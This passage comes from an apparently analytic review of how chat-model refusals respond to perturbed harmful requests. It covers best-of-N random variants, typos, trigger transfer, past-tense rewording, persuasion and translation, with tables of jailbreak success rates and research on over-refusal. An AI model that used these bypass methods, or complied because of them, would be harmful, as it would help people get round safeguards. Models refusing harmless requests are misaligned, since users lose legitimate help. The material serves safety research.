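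*PsychoSafe* (2026) used the same collection to test Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, which complied with 25.4% of the rewritten requests on average. That average combines slang, translations and encoded text, so it is weak evidence about typing errors. A version with extra training in refusing complied in only 9 of 22,971 tests, all with translated or encoded requests. To count this as robustness, we would also need to know how often that version refuses harmless requests.

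Frontier models probably read typos better than the 8-billion-parameter models in David and colleagues' test, but their accuracy on misspelt maths problems doesn't measure how many requests they only narrowly accept or refuse. If typos change 3% of decisions, a study would need a larger sample, about 1,100 harmful requests, to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. It would also have to send each request twice without typos to find out how many decisions change anyway.

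## Can an attacker search for a variant that a chat model will not refuse?

A few typing errors in a single request seldom change a chat model's decision, but an attacker can send thousands of versions and needs only one to succeed. Attacks on classifiers found successful versions quickly. TextFooler, for example, used an average of 166 queries per film review sentence, because each query returned a score showing whether an edit had helped.

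Refusals come without a score, but an attacker could try to estimate one by sending each version of a request many times and counting the compliant replies. Suppose the model complies with the original one time in 1,000 and with an edited version two times in 1,000 (invented numbers). The attacker would need about 23,500 replies to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. About 70 of the replies across both versions would be compliant, so the attacker would have succeeded long before learning whether the edit helped.

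*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) examined whether safety-tuned models withstand inputs optimised against them. It concluded that existing search attacks on text were too weak to test this, so their failure did not show that a model was safe. The paper also argued that safety training that ignores such inputs was unlikely to remove the risk. White-box searches, which use gradients to choose tokens much as HotFlip used them to choose letters, soon succeeded against open models. An attacker who sees only the replies can use the cruder method of changing the request at random and trying again.

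### Twenty-five tries

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 17 models. They took 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and used each of six methods to make 25 random variants of each request. Three methods put a random string before, after or inside the request, and three replaced, inserted or deleted single characters. A judge model compared every reply with the original request.

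In the main tests, the models used greedy decoding, so nearly all the variation came from the changes to the text. On five safety-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters, the most effective method raised the success rate by 11.6 to 21.6 percentage points over a single unaltered request. Across the five models, changing characters raised the rate by an average of 14.4 points, compared with 5.4 points for adding random strings. GPT-4o complied with 34.9% of the unaltered requests. Deleting characters raised this to 44.2%, and no other method added more than 5.3 points.

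Larger models tended to resist better, but not always. After deletions, the success rate was 49.1% on Phi 3 Mini, 38.0% on the larger Phi 3 Small and 54.2% on Phi 3 Medium, the largest of the three.

These gains come from comparing 25 tries with one. Vega and colleagues also gave the unaltered requests 25 tries, at a higher temperature, to separate the effect of the edits from the effect of trying again. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at 1 it draws each token according to the probabilities it has computed. The table shows success rates for unaltered requests and for variants with deleted characters.

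| Model | One unaltered request, greedy | 25 variants, greedy | 25 unaltered tries, temperature 1 | 25 variants, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 29.8% | 26.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 40.0% | 44.9% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 25.6% | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 38.0% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 66.5% | 77.3% | 74.6% |

On four of the five models, repeating the unaltered request at temperature 1 succeeded more often than the misspelt variants did under greedy decoding. When both were sampled at temperature 1, deletions raised the success rate on three models, by 4.0 to 6.7 points, and lowered it on the other two.

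That comparison is slightly biased against deletions. An unaltered request counted as a success if one of 25 replies complied, but a request with deleted characters needed two, a rule meant to reduce the judge's mistakes. When one reply was enough for both, deletions raised the success rate by 3.8 to 19.6 points on four models and lowered it by 1.1 points on Llama 3.1. The looser rule also lets in more false successes, so the true effect of deletions probably lies between the two sets of figures. Either way, much of the original gain came from having more tries.

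### Ten thousand tries

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used 159 requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright, and sent up to 10,000 random variants of each to the leading models of 2024. Their program combined several kinds of character change, such as shuffled letters and odd capitals, while keeping the request readable. It stopped when GPT-4o, acting as the judge, classified a reply as harmful, and people later checked the flagged replies.

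When each request was sent once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. The table shows how the success rate grew with the number of variants.

| Variants per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.5% | 41.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 41.2% | 49.4% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 74.4% | 29.6% |
| 10,000 | 78.0% | 88.7% | 49.7% |

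Hughes and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, though they describe most of the successes as comprehensive. They also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so we can't tell from these rates how the models of 2026 would do.

Resending the same request unaltered worked much less well here than in the test by Vega and colleagues. After 500 tries at temperature 1, variants had succeeded for 3.5 times as many requests as unaltered resending on two of the three models, and for 22 times as many on the third. The third model is GPT-4o according to the paper's text, but the success rates there match the cost table only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are swapped. If so, 500 unaltered tries succeeded for about 2.5% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7% on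 Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19% on GPT-4o.

The difference between the two studies probably reflects how firmly the models refused the unaltered requests. The small models in the table of 25 tries complied with 14% to 47% of those requests straight away, so many of their refusals were presumably close calls that another random draw could reverse. If a model gives nearly all its probability to refusing, another draw will rarely help, and the attacker has to change the text to change the probabilities. The results at temperature 0 fit this explanation. With hardly any randomness in the replies, the variants lost only 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus, though they lost 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

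A variant that has worked once may not work again. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text variant another 100 times at temperature 1, it got a harmful reply about 30% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The paper's introduction gives about 20%, apparently because it also covers requests sent as images and sound.) By contrast, a classifier that mislabels a text will normally mislabel it every time, because it computes the same scores for the same text.

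The figures reported by Hughes and colleagues imply that some variants of a request were far more likely to succeed than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the first 50 variants of more than half of the requests it eventually answered, so a typical variant of those requests probably had no more than about a 2% chance of success. Yet successful variants worked again 46% of the time, which would be very unlikely if all variants of a request were equally good. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover reliable patterns, which is right in the sense that they found nothing that successful variants had in common.

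### Why the success rate rises so slowly

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 0.6% chance of complying with each request on every try, the attack would succeed for 45% of requests within 100 tries (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰) and for practically all of them within 10,000. The first figure is close to the observed 41%, but the second is far above the observed 78%. This is only an illustration, because the 0.6% is for unaltered text and represents one request out of 159. But no other constant rate would fit much better, because any rate high enough to give 41% after 100 tries gives nearly 100% after 10,000.

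The requests must therefore differ in difficulty. Suppose each variant has a 2% chance of getting an answer for half the requests and a 0.01% chance for the other half. The model complies about 1% of the time on the first try. After 100 tries, the attacker has an answer to 87% of the easier requests but only 1% of the harder ones, or 44% overall. After 10,000 tries, the attacker has an answer to 100% of the easier requests and 63% of the harder ones, or 82% overall. These invented numbers give a curve much like the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

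Hughes and colleagues described the curves with a formula,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, N is the number of variants per request, and a and b are constants that they fitted for each model. The left side falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 100%. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−b).

This works well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate was 41.2% after 100 tries and 62.7% after 1,000. Using natural logarithms, −log(0.412) = 0.887 and −log(0.627) = 0.467. Their ratio is 0.526, so b is about 0.28. Another tenfold increase in tries should give 0.467 × 0.526 = 0.246, or a success rate of 78.2%, and the measured rate was 78.0%. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the result after 10,000, their forecasts for text were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and were too low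 for the models that ended with high rates.

The formula would be useful to a developer who can't run 10,000 tries for every request. It also implies, as Hughes and colleagues suggest, that an attacker who tried enough variants would eventually get an answer to any request, but whether that is true depends on why the formula fits.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a model of this. Each request has an unknown chance θ of success per try, so the chance that N tries all fail is (1 − θ)^N. The paper assumes that θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. The average failure rate is then

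B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. For large N this shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the failure rate, so the result is the formula above with b = α. A small α means that many requests have a very low chance of success, which makes progress slow.

Nothing in this derivation is specific to chat models. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) notes that averaging over unequal success rates was already known to produce power laws or something close to them, but disputes that the curves for this attack follow a clean power law. In its own model, θ has a log-normal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve). This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution, so the failure rate eventually falls faster than any power of N. The two models could give similar failure rates for the first 10,000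 tries but different forecasts for a million.

Other researchers had reported that the success rate improves faster when N is very large. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited number of requests in a test. Once the attack has succeeded on all but the hardest request, the failure rate falls exponentially, as it would for any single request with a fixed chance of success on each attempt.

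Some of the difficulty seems to depend on the request rather than the model. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many variants each one had needed and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically 0.6 to 0.8. Two repeat runs on GPT-4o mini gave 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from different models agreed nearly as closely as rankings from repeat runs on the same model. The number of variants needed was much less predictable, and for a single request it often varied by several orders of magnitude.

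Two models with the same attack success rate across a whole collection of requests can therefore pose very different risks. One might refuse requests for the most dangerous information through all 10,000 tries and still have a rate of 78% because the attack succeeds on other requests. Another might give out the most dangerous information and consistently refuse only less dangerous requests.

### More tries, more mistakes

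A judge has more chances to make a mistake as the number of tries grows, so even 99.9% accuracy per reply is too low for a test with 10,000 tries. If a judge wrongly classifies one refusal in 1,000 as compliance, and its mistakes are independent, then among requests the model always refuses, it will report a false success for 9.5% after 100 tries and for nearly all after 10,000.

Vega and colleagues labelled 1,220 sets of replies themselves to measure how often the judge reported a success when the model had refused. It did so for 2.4% of unaltered requests, which had one reply each. For sets of 25 replies to variants, the judge reported at least one false success in 5.5% to 19.7% of cases, depending on the kind of change. If its mistakes had been independent, at 2.4% per reply, the figure would have been 46%, so the judge must have tended to make its mistakes on the same requests.

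Requiring two or three compliant replies out of 25 reduced false successes. For replaced characters, the rate fell from 19.7% to 4.9%, but the judge then missed 10.2% of real successes, up from none. This remedy doesn't suit a test with 10,000 tries, because the only real success may be a single reply.

That is why Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged replies by hand. They also programmed the attack to ignore very short replies and those that mostly repeated the request, since both were common among the false successes. Even so, the judge's mistakes could make the attack look less effective than it was. The program stopped at the first reply the judge flagged, so if a person later rejected that reply, the request counted as a failure without getting its remaining tries. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off, wrongly making it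 look as if the attack has reached a limit.

Nguyen and colleagues, whose comparison of judges was discussed earlier, also repeated requests without changing them. The success rate was 100% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 50% when judged by Qwen3 following the StrongREJECT instructions, and about 42% in an informal manual review. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes reflect a real chance of compliance or whether repeated sampling only produces more incoherent replies that a judge wrongly counts as successes. The manual review suggests that much of the effect is real, so a single refusal from a small open model is weak evidence that it will keep refusing the same request.

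The tries also need to be checked for near-duplicates. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which the hundred tries for each request were almost identical. The program had produced only one version of each request, and the model ran at temperature 0, so the replies differed only because of small irregularities in the computation. The paper recommends dividing the number of different replies to each request by the number of tries. In its main tests, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

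If the replies do differ, researchers can work out the success rate for smaller numbers of tries without running the attack again. With k successes among M stored replies, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N replies from M. Two successes among 100 replies, for instance, give a 19% chance of success within ten tries. On average the first success comes at position (M + 1)/(k + 1), which here is about the 34th try.

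### Does an attack on one model work on another?

An attacker who can't see a model's weights may search on an open model and hope that the result also works on the closed one. TextFooler's altered film reviews mostly failed on other classifiers. Early gradient-guided attacks on chat models seemed to do better. These attacks search for a trigger, a string of tokens that usually makes no sense to a reader, and add it to an otherwise unchanged request. Some triggers found on open models also worked on commercial ones, and many researchers came to believe that triggers transferred to chat models in general.

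In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this belief on 13 open models. They optimised three triggers for each model or group of models on the same 25 harmful requests, then measured how much each trigger raised the rate of harmful replies.

The triggers did not transfer consistently between models. Those optimised on the earlier work's groups of source models produced an average gain of zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Triggers made for Llama 2 7B didn't work on Llama 2 13B, or the other way round. Gradient-guided search had made it possible to attack some open models, but not all. Several triggers failed even on the model they were optimised for, and on Llama 2 13B the average gain from its own triggers was 4.0 points, or one request in 25.

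Attacks transferred worst to models trained with preference optimisation, which moves a model towards replies that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. But transfer also failed on OpenChat 3.5, which had not had this training for safety. When the search ran directly on the model under attack, models that had learned only by copying example replies were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues made such a model by training a base model on the replies of Llama 2 7B. The copy gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of ordinary harmful requests, compared with 0% for the original, yet the search broke through its refusals within a few steps. It had learned when to refuse but was easier to attack than the original, so a low rate of compliance with ordinary harmful requests is weak evidence that a model will withstand a search.

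Meade and colleagues don't claim that transferable triggers cannot exist. They stopped each search after 24 hours, and they confirmed that some triggers worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They were cautious about both results because OpenAI could have added filters or fixed the weakness without announcing it. Their findings may differ from earlier work partly because the earlier researchers judged replies by searching for refusal phrases, whereas Meade and colleagues used a model trained to recognise harmful content.

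In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) examine why an attack on one model might work on another. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal vectors. Their argument starts with a model that turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second model computes exactly the same output, but its internal vectors and weights are those of the first model, both transformed by the same rotation.

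Any change to x has the same effect on both models, because they give the same output for every input. But a change δ to the internal vector shifts the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. These shifts are equal only if the rotation happens to line up with the weights. For a random rotation, the second model's output is as likely to shift in the opposite direction as in the same one, and the shift is typically smaller relative to the first model's when the vectors contain more numbers. With 4,096 numbers, its size would average about 1.2% of the first model's shift.

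Experiments on language models supported the second half of the argument. Gupta and colleagues optimised vectors that they fed directly into one model, bypassing the tokenizer. These vectors mostly had no effect on other models, except those whose internal vectors were closely aligned with the first model's.

A variant that gets past one chat model may not get past another, because the models don't compute the same function. Two models may understand a request in much the same way but have learned to refuse different things. Gupta and colleagues optimised text triggers on pairs of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and tested the triggers on 14 other models without using any images. The same trigger could succeed on anything from 0% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model. Triggers seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model,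 presumably because those models had inherited most of the same behaviour.

Llama 2 7B and 13B come from the same developer but have different weights, which may be why Meade and colleagues saw no transfer of triggers between them. Random variants would probably transfer even less dependably, because they worked again in fewer than half of the attempts on the same model where they had first succeeded.

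## Does rewording a request change whether it is refused?

A classifier that labels a review "positive" because of the word "superb" may change the label when an attacker replaces it with "splendid". If refusals depended on particular words in the same way, removing the alarming words from a harmful request should make a chat model more likely to comply, and adding them to a harmless request should make it refuse. The model might then refuse a request such as "How do I kill the weeds in my drive?" (an invented example) because it contains "kill".

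Changing the style, tense or language of a request, unlike swapping in a synonym or paraphrasing it closely, can change what the request seems to be for. When it does, a different reply isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Style and language

Xie and colleagues wrote all 440 requests in SORRY-Bench as instructions, ten for each of 44 categories of possible harm, to keep the phrasing consistent until they deliberately changed it. They then rewrote each request in 20 ways, using six styles, five kinds of persuasion, four encodings and five languages. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 answered each version once. To classify the replies, Xie and colleagues used a small language model they had trained on 2,640 hand-labelled examples, which counted a reply as compliance only if it gave substantial help.

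*PsychoSafe* repeated most of this in 2026 with Qwen3.5-27B, using the same judge and 403 of the requests. The table shows how often five of the models complied. The rates for the four older models are sums of rounded figures, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Version of the request | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered instruction | 30% | 35% | 18% | 67% | 17% |
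| Question | 32% | 34% | 17% | 54% | not tested |
| Slang | 42% | 44% | 14% | 56% | 22% |
| Technical terms | 49% | 45% | 35% | 83% | not given |
| Logical appeal | 90% | 78% | 85% | 80% | 59% |
| French | 32% | 43% | 26% | 74% | 16% |
| Tamil | 31% | 69% | 74% | 18% | 35% |

Differences of up to about six points in the table could be due to chance, because the models sampled their replies at random. That figure is for two independent sets of replies to 440 requests, with a compliance rate near 30%.

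Turning an instruction into a question made almost no difference to most models, and slang had no consistent effect. Technical terms raised compliance on all eight of the older models, by 8 to 19 points. This is SORRY-Bench's closest test to a word-substitution attack, since specialist terms replace everyday ones. But technical language also makes a request sound as if it comes from a professional, so we can't tell from the results whether the models reacted to the absence of alarming words or to who seemed to be asking.

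Persuasion had by far the largest effect. The five kinds of persuasion raised GPT-4o's compliance from 30% to between 82% and 95%. In 2026 they raised Qwen3.5-27B's compliance from 17% to between 31% and 59%. But the persuasive versions do more than reword the request, because they add reasons to comply, some of them false. They are therefore not a fair test of rewording, just as adding an argument for a film's quality to a review would not fairly test whether rewording changes a sentiment classifier's output.

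Translation had opposite effects on Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. In Tamil, Malayalam and Marathi, Gemma complied 55 to 60 points more often than in English, while Mistral complied 28 to 58 points less often, apparently because it could barely follow the request. GPT-4o's compliance rate stayed within four points of its English rate in all five languages. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, replies that only returned a translation misled some judges. This probably doesn't explain Gemma's increase, because Xie and colleagues trained their judge to count a reply that merely repeats the request as a refusal. For Qwen3.5-27B, French and Chinese made no difference, but Tamil still doubled the compliance rate.

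*PsychoSafe* gives no separate rates for technical terms, dialects, misspellings or Marathi. Its overall average of 25.4% implies that these four averaged about 22%, or five points above the unaltered requests.

### A synonym search would need a score

SORRY-Bench has no rewriting that only replaces a few words with synonyms. Neither it nor *PsychoSafe* searches for the most damaging words the way TextFooler does. Their results show how models respond to one rewriting of each kind, so a search could find exceptions they miss, as it did for classifiers.

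Running TextFooler itself on refusals would take many queries, because an attacker who sees only replies would have to estimate a compliance rate for every version of the request. At 23,500 replies per version, as in the earlier example, ranking the words of a twelve-word request would take more than 300,000 replies before the attacker tried any synonyms.

Requests near the boundary would need far fewer replies. A researcher with the model's weights could also measure how each word changes the probability that the reply opens with an apology. This would show how much refusal depends on individual words, although an opening apology is an imperfect sign of refusal.

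### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested rewording harmful requests in the past tense, which keeps most of the content words. They took 100 requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write up to 20 past-tense versions of each. An attack counted as successful if at least one version got a harmful reply. They then repeated the test with the future tense. The table gives success rates according to two judge models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B.

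| Model | Direct request (GPT-4) | Past tense (GPT-4) | Past tense (Llama) | Future tense (GPT-4) | Future tense (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% | 42% |

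The jump from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o reflects both the past tense and the 20 tries. A single past-tense version per request already raised the rate to 57%, so most of the increase came from the rewording. Random typos never had an effect this large on a single try.

The measured success rate also depends on which model judges the replies. For past-tense requests to the models in the table, Llama 3 70B counted 18 to 28 fewer successes per 100 requests than GPT-4 did. Some of this disagreement is probably because it was unclear how useful the replies were. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read the replies of o1-preview and its smaller version, o1-mini, and found many that would be less useful to an attacker, such as general advice on writing an article when the original request was for the article itself.

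That example points to a problem with the test. Putting a request in the past tense changes little if it asks for a method, but it turns a request to write something into a question about what people wrote. For most models, the attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and other economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more conspicuous words, which are enough to cause a refusal. This would fit the idea that refusals depend partly on vocabulary. But these requests may also ask for a particular text more often, and the attack was sometimes less effective on very specific requests, such as one for a poem about a particular event. The results by category can't separate these two explanations.

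The future-tense results show that tense itself matters, at least for some models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, past-tense rewording succeeded 53% of the time and future-tense rewording 5%. If any rewording were enough, the two rates should have been equal. They were close on R2D2, a model with extra training against gradient-guided triggers (98% and 94%). Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons for the difference. The training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or the models may treat questions about the past as less dangerous.

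The second reason is sensible up to a point. Historians and journalists ask how crimes happened, and a model should usually help them. But the models included detail that they would have withheld from someone who asked directly. In the successful attacks on the o1 models, the summary of the model's reasoning included a note that the request might be harmful, so a missed alarming word doesn't explain the failure to refuse. The model often answered because the request was about the past.

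Resistance to one kind of attack did not reliably predict resistance to another. An older attack, which uses triggers optimised on the open model Vicuna, succeeded for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on the newer GPT-4o. Rewording requests in the past tense succeeded for 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o, according to the same judge.

### Training on the missing examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. To stop the model from refusing everything, they added ordinary conversations to the training data, from about 900 to about 19,300 depending on the mix. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

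| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense success (GPT-4 judge) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training also made the model refuse more often when requests it had not seen in the past tense were put that way, so it did more than memorize 50 answers. It also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The mix with 2% refusals gave the best compromise. It compared well with Llama 3 8B, which had a similar success rate for past-tense attacks (27%) but refused 19% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the balance further.

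They did not test the retrained model on the future tense or any other rewording, so the experiment shows that developers can close a known gap, but not whether closing one gap helps with the next. This result also limits what a new past-tense test could show. If a 2026 model refused all the past-tense requests, its refusal training might generalise better than GPT-4o's did, or its developers might have added past-tense examples after reading the paper.

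Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrast safety tuning's failure to generalise across tenses with earlier evidence that it generalises well across languages. Xie and colleagues' results support that evidence for GPT-4o, but not for Gemma 7B or the Llama 3 models, which complied far more often in Tamil than in English. How well refusals carry over from the training examples seems to depend on both the model and the kind of change made to the request.

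### What the request asks for

*Prompt Injection Evaluations*, an exploratory study from 2026, compares the effect of phrasing with the effect of what the model has to produce. It used 66 requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused. Each request had 25 variants across five kinds of change, such as giving the model a role, asking about a hypothetical case or asking for more or less detail. The 3,274 usable replies were sorted by hand into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance.

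GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the variants, but it complied at least partly with one or more variants of 31.8% of its requests. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 95.6% and 27.7%. The two models fully complied with about the same share of variants, 3.4% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for GPT-4.1. Partial compliance was rarer but differed more, at 1.0% for GPT-4o and 1.7% for GPT-4.1.

In the study, the kind of rephrasing made a detectable but small difference. Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other, was 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-4.1. The kind of output seemed to matter much more.

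| Output requested | GPT-4o, not fully refused | GPT-4.1, not fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| Text for ransomware, such as a ransom note | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Code for a keylogger | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Other or mixed | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Malware code | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models plausibly refuse working malware more firmly than a threatening note, which takes no technical skill to write, but the study doesn't give the number of original requests in each row. Four and six exceptions among 25 variants would give rates of exactly 16.0% and 24.0%, so the whole first row could come from a single request. The study reports that its result holds after a statistical correction for variants of the same request, but if a category contains only one or a few requests, no correction can show how other requests of that kind would behave.

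Some of the exceptions may also have been reasonable answers. One kind of change added limits, such as asking for only a high-level description without operational detail, and another moved the request towards general concepts. A model that refuses to write something but explains it in general terms when asked has responded to a real difference between the requests, although *Prompt Injection Evaluations* describes the variants as preserving the meaning.

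The study selected requests that had already been refused, and it doesn't report rerunning them with their original wording. Some of those refusals may have been borderline cases that the model would have answered on another try, as happened with the small models tested by Vega and colleagues. We therefore can't attribute all the exceptions to rewording. They do show that a single refusal of one wording is weak evidence about how a model will respond to similar wordings.

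### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Tests of over-refusal show whether wording shared with harmful requests is enough to make a model refuse harmless ones. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) contains 250 harmless requests that look unsafe and 200 harmful ones built on the same sentence patterns. A model that reacted only to those patterns would refuse about the same share of both groups.

*PsychoSafe* reports that Qwen3.5-27B refused 59.0% of the harmful requests and 13.2% of the harmless ones, counting partial refusals. The model could evidently tell the two groups apart to some extent, but it made many errors in both directions. Adding a long instruction on how to respond to sensitive messages raised refusals to 78.5% of the harmful requests and 24.0% of the harmless ones, so the model became more cautious in general as well as better at refusing harmful requests.

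In the same study, the version of Qwen3.5-27B with extra refusal training complied with almost none of the rewritten SORRY-Bench requests. It refused only 3.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, so it wasn't refusing everything. But it also refused only 17.0% of XSTest's harmful requests, far fewer than before the extra training.

*PsychoSafe* attributes this to the narrow range of the training data, which covered five areas such as self-harm and weapons. That can't be the whole explanation, because SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories and the model refused requests in all of them. The training data and SORRY-Bench both draw on public collections of harmful requests, so the model may have learned how requests in those collections are usually written. If so, it was relying on wording after all, and neither the 19 rewritings nor the harmless half of XSTest would have revealed this. The two tests also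 used different judges, which may account for part of the contrast.

### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to the harmful requests that developers use in safety tuning. Most of the words in such a request are harmless. A request for help with a burglary may mention an office, a filing cabinet and some documents, and it may begin with a polite phrase that people use for all sorts of questions. Since the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing. Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers. (They have nothing to do with the optimised strings called triggers in the previous section.)

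The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the new version. One result was a request about retrieving documents legally and securely from an office filing cabinet. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless request at three increasing distances from the original. Level 1 says the same thing in other words. Level 2 leaves out a detail, such as "legally" in this example. Level 3 keeps only the general idea, here obtaining documents safely from an office.

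Xue and colleagues retrained two models to refuse. One was a version of Llama 3 8B without its original safety tuning, and the other was Llama 2 7B. Training minimised a weighted sum of two losses,

L = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests),

where the correct reply is a refusal in the first term and a helpful answer in the second. The table shows the share of the harmless test requests that each model refused before training and after training with α = 0.2.

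| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

The step to level 1 is better evidence about the role of individual words than the fall from the first row to the last, which Xue and colleagues emphasise. Rephrasing a request while keeping its content lowered the refusal rate by less than one point in both retrained models. Refusals became much less common only when the request lost some of its content. On average, then, these models seem to have learned to refuse a subject or situation rather than particular words. Some requests may still have switched from refused to answered while others did the reverse, which the average would not show, and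 nobody searched for the rephrasing most likely to cause a switch.

Similarity to the training requests can't explain all of the over-refusal, either. In another test, Xue and colleagues used a general collection of about 22,000 instructions and answers as the harmless half of the training data. The retrained Llama 3 refused 95.8% of a set of school maths problems, up from none before training, though such problems have little in common with burglary or fraud. The model had apparently learned to refuse almost anything that didn't resemble its harmless examples.

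With 248 harmless requests made from the refusal triggers in place of the 22,000 instructions, the model refused only 1.0% of the maths problems. On a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, still far above the 16.8% before any retraining. But compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 1.4% to 8.0% on SORRY-Bench. All these rates come from searching replies for refusal phrases, so a reply that apologised and then helped would count as a refusal.

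### One added word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made a much smaller change, adding a single word to the end of each of 900 harmless science, maths and general-knowledge questions. The word could be polite, irrelevant ("banana") or rude, up to strong profanity. If an offensive word were enough to cause a refusal, the seven models tested should have declined many of these questions.

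The models hardly ever refused. The highest refusal rate was 2.13%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the general-knowledge questions, followed by 1.42% for the same model on science and 1.22% for GPT-5-nano on general knowledge. The five open models stayed below 0.3% on every set. The added words lowered accuracy in most models, and irrelevant words often lowered it more than mildly rude ones. These effects shrank and mostly disappeared when the models could answer freely instead of with a single token.

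The single-token limit also makes the refusal rates hard to interpret, because a model has little room to decline in one token. Shimgekar and colleagues don't break the rates down by type of word, so the few refusals can't be linked to profanity. They also didn't test harmful requests. Because quiz questions are far from anything a model would normally refuse, one rude word is unlikely to change the decision, but it might do so for a request that the model only narrowly accepts.

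## Why can a model understand a misspelt request and still fail to refuse it?

The older classifiers misjudged misspelt text because they could not recognise the altered words. That can't be the usual reason a chat model fails to refuse a misspelt request, since in the test of ordinary typos Llama 3.1 8B probably changed its decision about whether to refuse several requests that it had understood despite the typos.

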